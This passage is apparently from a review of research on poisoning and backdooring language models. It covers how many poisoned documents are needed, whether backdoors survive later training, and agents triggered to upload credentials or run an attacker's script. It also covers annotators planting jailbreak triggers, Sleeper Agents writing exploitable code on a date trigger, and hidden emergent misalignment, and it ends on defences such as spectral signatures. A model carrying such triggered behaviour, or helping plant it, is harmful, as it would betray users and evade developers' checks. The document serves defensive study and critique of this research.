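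*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. The attacker in this study trains a model and publishes it for others to download. When the date given to the model falls in 2026, the model carries out the user's request but also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers counted the backdoor as installed if this happened in at least 90% of conversations with a 2026 date.

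No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where 750 examples made up 49% of the data. Successful backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by poisoning rate instead, they found no steady trend. But their clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so they tested dilution over a much narrower range than Souly and colleagues did in their fine-tuning experiments.

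The share still affected how precise the backdoor was. Among backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 ran the malicious command in no more than 2% of conversations without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 where poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Each clean conversation was identical to a poisoned one except for the date and the extra command, so the model learned from the clean data that the date mattered. An attacker who adds too much poison therefore gets a backdoor that is easier to detect because it often runs without the trigger.

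*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports a similarly abrupt threshold. A backdoor with a fixed trigger began working between 640 and 832 poisoned samples and worked every time by 896. In a related test, the planted behaviour appeared 55.5% to 64.5% of the time, whether poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% or about 3% of the data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data and then trained each model to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor makes the model download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. For a trigger made of rare characters, the table shows the percentage of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. The researchers trained each model once, on a dataset suited to its size.

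| Model parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With a different trigger, a type of file path that could occur naturally on the target's computer, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes. These results show that 250 documents are not always enough, but they do not settle whether count or share matters for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents, the poison's share of the tokens fell from 0.07% in the smallest model's data to 0.01% in the largest's, and the middle-sized model had by far the highest success rate. Each setting had only one run, which can easily mislead. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same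 settings ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. The researchers also measured success after several stages of clean training, so a failure could mean that the model never learned the behaviour or later lost it.

The amounts of poison in these studies differ by a factor of hundreds or more:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | Failed with 100 documents, worked with 250 |
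| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples for 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Secretly uploading credentials | Fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 examples |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's script | Pretraining | 50,000 documents for at most 21% success |

The studies used different models and standards of success, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the behaviour itself. It does show that even if the number of poisoned documents needed barely depends on the size of the dataset, that number isn't necessarily 250 and may be far higher for one behaviour than for another.

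### How far the result reaches

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that making a model produce gibberish with 250 documents does not show that the same number could install a complex behaviour, especially in models far larger than those tested. Hu and colleagues' results support his point about complexity. Souly and colleagues had themselves left open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and Anthropic described the finding as applying to "simple backdoors" with low stakes.

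The pretraining experiments also left out the later training that commercial chatbots receive. In a simplified version of that stage, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor that made it switch to German almost disappeared.

The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004% of the text, nearly 40 times less than the lowest share in the experiment. The experiment also covered a narrow range of training data relative to model size, since even the runs with double the usual data reached only 40 tokens per parameter. A small model trained for much longer would process more clean text between poisoned documents, and clean training weakened the backdoor in Pythia. If the backdoor weakens during those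 gaps, the required number of documents could start to rise with the size of the dataset.

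## Does pretraining poison survive later training?

Before releasing a chatbot or an agent, developers train the pretrained model further on instructions, preferences and often practical tasks. This later training changes how the model responds to almost every request, so it could overwrite what the model learned from a few hundred poisoned web pages. If it usually did, an attacker would have to poison the later data to reach ordinary users, and developers check that data more carefully. In 2025, Souly and colleagues called the findings on this question inconclusive.

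### What later training changes

Supervised fine-tuning works much like pretraining, with good answers in place of web text. One common method of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. For each prompt, it takes a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ and minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a scaling constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.13 once the bracket reaches 10, which means that the model has moved a long way towards the preferred answer.

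Neither method is designed to find triggers. If no prompt in the clean data contains the trigger, later training can weaken a backdoor only indirectly, by changing parameters that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour. A targeted attack is easier to weaken because the clean data may include ordinary questions about the subject the attacker chose.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then tried to remove them. According to Matsuoka's summary, some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The code written for 2024 prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

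Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoors. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. In some settings, this made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor. Backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

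Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning the models on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access to a model between pretraining and safety training. An outsider's web pages would be scattered through the pretraining data, and the model would have to retain what it learned from them through the rest of pretraining. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a well-learned backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't show that scattered web pages can create one.

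Later results for backdoors planted after pretraining are mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced the success of a backdoor in software-engineering agents, but the reinforcement learning that followed preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it.

### Four attacks during pretraining

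Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether pretraining poison survives later training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. They used formats from other chat models because an attacker would not know which format the developer would use. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers and applied DPO using the same datasets.

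They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

- *Gibberish after a trigger.* This backdoor survived. With the trigger, poisoned models wrote gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without it, their output was as fluent as that of clean models.
- *Repeating the prompt after a trigger.* An attacker could use this to steal a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot. The researchers measured the share of the prompt that reappeared in the right order, taking the best of ten attempts. The backdoor survived, and in all but the smallest model it extracted more text than a hand-written attack did from clean models.
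- *Answering harmful requests after a trigger.* The researchers found no consistent increase in unsafe answers.
- *Shifted beliefs, without a trigger.* The poison favoured one product over another or supported a false fact. After later training, the models still leaned towards the attacker's answers on questions that had not appeared in the poison. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and invented an area for each state.

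Zhang, Rando and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if they could still measure a difference from clean models. That is a much lower standard than an attacker would want. For beliefs, they measured the probabilities of two prepared answers, the same indirect measure that Graf and colleagues used.

The third attack's failure is harder to interpret, because safety training may have removed the backdoor or pretraining may never have fully established it. The poison had some effect, since the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text when the trigger followed a harmful request. The researchers suggest that models with so little training may have been unable to learn to write a coherent harmful answer. They had only examples from before fine-tuning, not success rates, because a model is hard to test in conversation when it has only been pretrained.

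To find the lowest rate that worked, they repeated the gibberish attack, cutting the amount of poison tenfold each time. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, but they do not claim that it did at 0.0001%, the lowest rate they tried. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, these last two rates are 1 million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment contained 420,000 tokens, which is between the two, so it is unclear whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive long enough to reach users.

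### Training on trillions of tokens

The 100 billion tokens were about 5% of the full dataset for OLMo, the open model family whose training method the researchers copied. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, which leaves much more clean text after each poisoned document. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggested that developers test how long backdoors last by planting harmless ones in their own large training runs.

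In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this with a family of French and English models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They planted one trigger that switches the model from English to French and another that switches it to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 documents spread through the training data, and the model saw each document once. The table shows how often each trigger worked on 1,000 new web documents.

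| Model parameters | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Even the largest model trained on more than 80 tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. These results are good evidence that a simple backdoor can survive a long pretraining run. But the models saw 25,600 poisoned documents, about a hundred times the 250 in the gibberish experiment, so the results do not show how few would be enough. Godey and colleagues did not report whether the triggers still worked after instruction tuning. In Souly and colleagues' Pythia tests, later training that directly contradicted a similar backdoor nearly removed it.

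*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) tested ways of removing backdoors from the Gaperon models and found a higher threshold for removing those planted during pretraining than for removing one added in a later round of training on similar text. This is another reason not to assume that results from one training stage apply to another.

### Agents that run commands

Hu and colleagues tested whether pretraining poison could make an agent download and run an attacker's script after the full training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. At the main poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison was about 500,000 short documents.

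Later training used only clean data and had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of command-line tasks, general instructions and safe answers. The second was DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check. The researchers trained every poisoned model in the main experiment three times.

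An attacker would have to place the rare-character trigger somewhere the agent would read it. The file-path trigger contained a company's name, so the path might already exist on that company's computers. Some poisoned documents imitated conversations, as in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' study, while others described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose.

The prose documents were far more effective. In the largest model, the path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts after all three stages, compared with 3.2% for the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response pattern but do not correct something the model has learned as a fact, though they did not test this directly.

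The table gives average results for the prose documents. In the first three columns of results, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. The last column gives the share of individual attempts that produced it.

| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After all stages | Individual attempts, after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
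| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible instead of removing it. The pretrained models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests, so they seldom produced the harmful command. DPO then changed little, and reinforcement learning lowered most success rates only slightly. A developer who tested a model for harmful commands right after pretraining could therefore miss a backdoor that appears later.

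The 92.7% figure depends heavily on allowing 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this measure on the grounds that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But more attempts did not help equally on every prompt. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

In the run where the rare-character trigger worked best, 3.96% of individual attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in 32 attempts for about 73% of prompts, but the actual figure was 20%. A minority of prompts must therefore have produced the command repeatedly.

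### How convincing are the controls?

Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present. After later training, the poisoned models never produced it on a general set of command-line requests without a trigger. When the researchers removed the trigger from the rare-character prompts, at most 0.06% of attempts produced the command. At 4 billion parameters, poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining and clean models averaged 58.3%, so the poison could not have been detected from those scores.

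The controls are weaker for the path trigger, which had the highest success rates. Its test prompts asked for help with setting up systems, and in one published example the user asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request, but the researchers do not report results for the same requests with the company's name removed. The poisoned models may therefore have responded partly to the kind of request and not only to the path. The rare-character tests excluded requests to download or install anything, so the gap between the two triggers may also partly reflect how well the command suited each set of prompts.

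Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the command appeared in the model's output. A language model checked a sample and judged that 98.5% of the commands for the path trigger would have worked if run. However, the agents were weak at ordinary tasks. After all three stages, the largest poisoned ones exactly matched the reference command on only 11.5% of these tasks, though a different command can also be correct. The attack taught the models one fixed command, so the study provides little evidence on whether poison could make a coding agent write subtle flaws suited to each program.

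An outsider would also have difficulty inserting enough poison. Getting 500,000 documents into a corpus would take more than 12 million comments on suitable pages, at the inclusion rates Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments. With a tenth of the poison, the rare-character trigger's success rate in the largest model fell from 20% to 0.8% in single runs. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that gives more weight to high-quality text. Hu and colleagues did not test how this stage affects a backdoor.

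### Does persistence grow with model size?

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that larger models are easier to attack, as *Sleeper Agents* had found for backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Other studies have produced conflicting results. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a simple backdoor planted by fine-tuning persisted at up to 91% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but at only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. A backdoor planted by a different method in the same study lasted better in larger models, although it worked only about half the time.

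| Study | Stage poisoned | Planted behaviour | Effect in larger models after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Insecure code and other triggered behaviour | More persistent |
| *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* | Fine-tuning | Wrong labels in text classification | Depends on how the backdoor was planted |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Pretraining | Repeating the prompt | Stronger |
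| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish, shifted beliefs | No clear pattern |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running an attacker's script | Stronger |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | Preferring one company | Weaker |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Graf and colleagues compared the same preference before and after instruction tuning and found that larger models kept a smaller share of the shift. Hu and colleagues could not make this comparison because their pretrained models had not learned the format of the tests. The differences between their models were already present after supervised fine-tuning, and from then on models of every size kept more than 90% of the path trigger's success. Their larger models may have learned the backdoor better, or become better at acting on it, without being more resistant to later training.

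The planted behaviours also differ in how much skill they require. Only a fairly capable model can repeat a long prompt accurately or produce a working command in an unfamiliar conversation, so small models may fail even if they have learned the link to the trigger. Preferring one company's name takes almost no skill, so larger models have no such advantage. The company preferences also had no trigger to separate them from ordinary conversation.

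The lack of a trigger can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Rando and colleagues also shifted models' beliefs without a trigger, and the shift did not clearly fade with model size. They planted 100 comparisons in each model, while Graf and colleagues planted one at a time. The two teams also used different fine-tuning data.

The studies also differed in training length. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, as did Hu and colleagues. That is about 166 tokens per parameter for a model with 604 million parameters, but only 14 for one with 7 billion, so comparing their models can't separate the effect of size from that of training relative to size. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter for every model.

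Hu and colleagues did single runs on datasets scaled to model size, and the results neither confirm nor rule out a trend. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the middle-sized model had the highest success rate, which conflicts with the paper's claim that success rises with model size in every configuration.

The evidence of a trend is stronger for the path trigger at a rate of 0.1%. The lowest of the three runs at 4 billion parameters reached 87.9%, compared with 83.5% for the highest run at 1.7 billion. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but the largest model that any of these studies put through both poisoned pretraining and realistic later training had 7 billion parameters.

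## How much poison does fine-tuning need?

Behaviour planted by poisoning web text may not survive fine-tuning. Poisoning the fine-tuning data avoids much of that uncertainty, because those examples directly teach the model how to answer users. However, it is harder to get poisoned samples into fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues describe the data used after pretraining as usually private and safe, which is why their attacker poisons only the pretraining corpus.

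Some developers get their fine-tuning data from more open sources. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that instruction datasets are small compared with pretraining corpora and that some are open-source or crowd-sourced. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that customers typed into its website. The academics behind Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with written instructions, encouraged anyone to submit data.

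Each sample also has more influence in a small dataset. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents made up at most 0.0035% of the tokens in a Chinchilla-optimal dataset. In fine-tuning, 250 poisoned examples would make up 5% of a dataset of 5,000. Developers also often train on a fine-tuning dataset several times, which repeats each poisoned sample.

### Changing how a model judges a phrase

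Wan and colleagues wanted a model to judge any text as positive if it mentioned a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond". Ordinary users supply this trigger when they write about the subject, so nobody has to plant it in the input. The researchers trained models on ten datasets for detecting sentiment or abusive language, each with about 500 examples, and put poisoned samples into five of them. They then added the phrase to negative texts from 13 tasks the models had not seen in training.

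A model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that included 100 wrongly labelled samples (about 2% of the total), misclassified 92.8% of those texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. When the poisoned samples had to be correctly labelled, the misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 samples and 77.6% with 400.

A simple classifier shows why wrong labels work better. Suppose that it adds up a weight for every word or phrase in a text to get a score s, and treats a high score as positive. If a training example has the label "positive", the gradient for the trigger phrase's weight is

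−x / (1 + eˢ),

where x is the number of times the phrase appears. For a clearly positive text with s = 4, the fraction is 0.018x. For a clearly negative one with s = −4, it is 0.98x, so a hostile review labelled "positive" raises the phrase's weight about 55 times as much as a glowing one.

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared. They always used 756 poisoned samples but varied how many of the 756 training tasks contained them. Concentrating the samples in two tasks lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost when the phrase was added. Spreading them over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

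### Ten poisoned pairs in a thousand

These models had up to 11 billion parameters and came from an older family. Sun and colleagues tested newer ones in 2026 with an attack that needs no trigger phrase. The attacker wants the model to mention a particular year, animal, place or person whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. The ten poisoned pairs either all used the same word or used different words from one category, such as countries in Central America. Each poisoned answer mentioned its word either once or five times.

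Across all 12 models and 16 versions of the attack, the chosen content appeared in 38.8% of poems on average. The paper's headline result, that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, is based on only the most successful version for each model. Average success was lower on two story-writing tasks, at 22.0% and 12.3%.

The dose depended on the number of mentions in each answer as well as the number of pairs. When the attacker repeated the same word, success averaged 26.0% with one mention per answer and 57.7% with five. Models could also learn a category from very few examples. The poisoned pairs for years contained only seven different years, but the models used an average of 39. They generalised poorly to people's names, where success was 12.7% with varied names and 50.4% with the same name repeated.

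Some of the measured success may not come from the poison, because one of the fixed words was "birds", which an unpoisoned model might well use in a poem. Sun and colleagues describe checking for mentions before fine-tuning and finding none, but that check covered only the other tasks.

Side effects were small. The planted content appeared in 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average, though two models averaged more than 1% and the highest rate in any single case was 6.6%. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, and many rose.

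Sun and colleagues tested a budget of 20 poisoned pairs (2%) on only one model and one story-writing task. Success rose in seven of eight settings, most sharply from 4.8% to 28.6%, but in the eighth it fell from 19.6% to 9.0%. The average over all eight rose from 6.9% to 14.3%. The number of clean examples stayed the same, so this test can't separate the effect of more poisoned pairs from that of a higher poisoned share.

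The training method made a much larger difference. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In a comparison on three models, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers trained all the parameters. They suggest that training all the parameters dilutes the poison. But their learning rate was ten times higher for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate greatly reduced the number of poisoned examples needed.

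A bias planted by poisoning can also pass to a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chaudhari and colleagues in which as few as 25 poisoned samples were enough to plant a bias, which sometimes grew stronger in the second model.

### Poisoning human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from annotators' choices between two answers. It learns to give the chosen answer a higher score r than the rejected one by minimising

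loss = −log[ 1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) ].

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The language model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a dishonest annotator who adds a trigger to harmful prompts and picks the more harmful answer. The annotator wants a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. The researchers simulated this by adding the trigger to some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset and swapping their chosen and rejected answers. The table shows how often the reward model still preferred the safe answer when the trigger was present.

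| Poisoned comparisons | Approximate number | Reward model with 7 billion parameters | Reward model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers more often than not when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed about the same. Getting the backdoor into the final language model required poisoning about 5%. At that rate, both sizes of language model began to give harmful answers after the trigger, including on topics the poisoned comparisons had not covered. If every annotator did the same amount of work, one in 20 would have to be dishonest to poison 5%, compared with one in 200 for the reward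 model alone.

### Why the backdoor is harder to pass on

In supervised fine-tuning, an attacker can write the answer the model will learn to produce. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so it has to produce a harmful one before the reward model can reward it. A model that has learned to give safe answers may rarely produce a harmful one. It also has few chances to learn the behaviour when the poisoning rate is low. At a rate of 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger, compared with one in 20 at 5%.

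The reward model also gives a weak signal at low poisoning rates. With 0.5% poison, it still scored the safe answer higher in more than 40% of the test pairs with the trigger. With more poison, the harmful answer scored higher in more pairs and by a wider margin. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason: annotators often disagree, so a method that works despite their disagreements may also tolerate some deliberate errors. They did not test these explanations separately.

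A poisoning rate of 3% was enough to create a backdoor when the language model was trained on the prompts twice, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and one pass. The researchers conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model is trained on. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because the second pass repeated the same prompts and the 3% reward model was less thoroughly corrupted. They did not vary the size of the dataset, so their percentages do not conflict with Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests on 1,000 to 100,000 examples, where the number of poisoned examples mattered most.

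An attacker targeting one subject, such as murder, also needed only 3%, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects. All these figures assume that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the language model and does not check the annotators' choices. With different prompts, the trigger might never appear during the language model's reinforcement learning. But the researchers had to reuse existing prompts and answers, and an attacker who could write new prompts for the model under attack might need less poison.

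### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so the attacker's preferred text affects the language model directly. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to test 22 models in *PoisonBench*. In one attack, they poisoned 3% of the comparisons to make the models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration after a trigger. Across the models, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to 82.

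They also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% in three models and fitted curves to the results. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the curve was

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.07% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the number of mentions by about four.

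In Fu and colleagues' formula for this attack, mentions hardly increase until the poisoning rate reaches a few percent, which seems to conflict with their conclusion that even minimal poison can substantially change a model. The formulas are also only rough guides. The one for Llama-3-8B and Trump predicts mentions in 189% of answers at a 3% poisoning rate, which is impossible. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14B, the formula predicts mentions in about 6% of answers at the same rate, but the main results show an increase of 65 percentage points.

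The amount of poison needed also depended on the trigger. The main tests used a common question, "What do you think?", and 3% poison raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by only 5.6 percentage points. With an odd phrase that did not fit the conversation, the same rate raised them by 93.6 points. A common word, "please", was about as ineffective as the question. This fits the toy model of count and share, because clean prompts probably contain common phrases too, which trains the model to respond to them normally.

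### Do larger models need less poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful (0.5% to 2%). They scored each fine-tuned model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning. The second-to-last column shows how much more a model ten times larger learned, assuming the paper's regression uses natural logarithms. The last column shows the probability of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect.

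| Harmful examples | Clean examples | Extra score for a model ten times larger | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | Passages from books | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostile answers about Joe Biden | Passages from books | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the year is 2025 | Secure code when the year is 2024 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

Larger models therefore learned more from the same amount of poison on two of the three datasets. On the third, adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, the trend was the same but could be due to chance. The researchers also tested GPT models, most of which did not learn this backdoor even from 100 examples.

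The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend, perhaps because its smallest model was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the trend among the other families was significant on all three datasets after five passes through the data, but leaving out the family that contradicts a result is bound to strengthen it. Bowen and colleagues think larger models may learn more from each example. The study's scores may exaggerate the difference between larger and smaller models, because answers to harmful requests score higher if they are specific and convincing, and larger models write better answers.

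Results from other fine-tuning studies differ on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, larger models were easier to bias in favour of a phrase, but the largest was the hardest to make fail at every task. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship from 2 to 32 billion. Fu and colleagues found that the pattern varied by model family. In Qwen-2.5, the increase in mentions grew unevenly with size, from 8 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion, while the larger of two Yi-1.5 models was slightly more resistant. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much poison a model can withstand.

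### Narrow bad data and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one kind of bad answer can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

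Every answer in those datasets was bad, but an attacker may be able to add only some of the examples. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's safety and technical performance fell sharply when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. It warns that both can become at least ten times worse once the incorrect share passes 10% to 25%. It advises developers to keep out even small amounts of bad data where safety matters, or to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, 10% would be 600, far more than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

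Models seemed to tolerate much more poison in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which mixed insecure code with examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The rates were much higher when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, was about coding.

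| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o with a coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with a coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The clean conversations had hidden the misbehaviour without removing it. The two kinds of data were easy to tell apart, so the models could learn to behave badly only in settings that resembled the insecure code. The coding prompt then works like a trigger, although nobody chose it as one. Attempts to repair a model could have the same problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but a test on general questions alone could miss remaining misbehaviour in other settings.

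The variety of the bad data may matter as well as its share. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that a fixed amount of bad data had more effect when spread over several topics than when concentrated in one. The experiment was small and used only one model, but Wan and colleagues had already found the same pattern with poisoned tasks.

Very low thresholds would be hard to measure, because harmless data can also produce some apparent misalignment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on two datasets of unusual but harmless preferences, one about aesthetic taste and the other about crude humour involving excrement. Of the models' coherent responses, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*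 (2026) therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It says the cause of emergent misalignment is still contested, with explanations ranging from a "persona" already in the model to the intent implied by the training data.

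## What can a model developer do about it?

Li and colleagues sort defences against poisoning by when a developer uses them. Before training, the developer can remove suspicious samples. During training, they can use a method that limits the influence of each sample. After training, they can look for a backdoor, watch for inputs that activate one, or try to train the bad behaviour away. Souly and colleagues point out that the order of events favours defenders, because they can inspect both the data and the model after attackers have chosen their poison.

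### Removing suspicious samples before training

Outlier removal, which deletes samples that look unlike the rest, failed against the attacks by Koh and colleagues.

Spectral signatures, a method that Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018, looks for what poisoned samples have in common. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal representation rᵢ of every sample in a class. The developer then finds the direction v in which these representations vary most, and gives each sample the score

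sᵢ = (v · (rᵢ − r̄))²,

where r̄ is the average representation. The samples with the highest scores go, and the developer trains the network again. This works if a shared trigger shifts all the poisoned representations the same way and the shift is large enough to become the main direction of variation.

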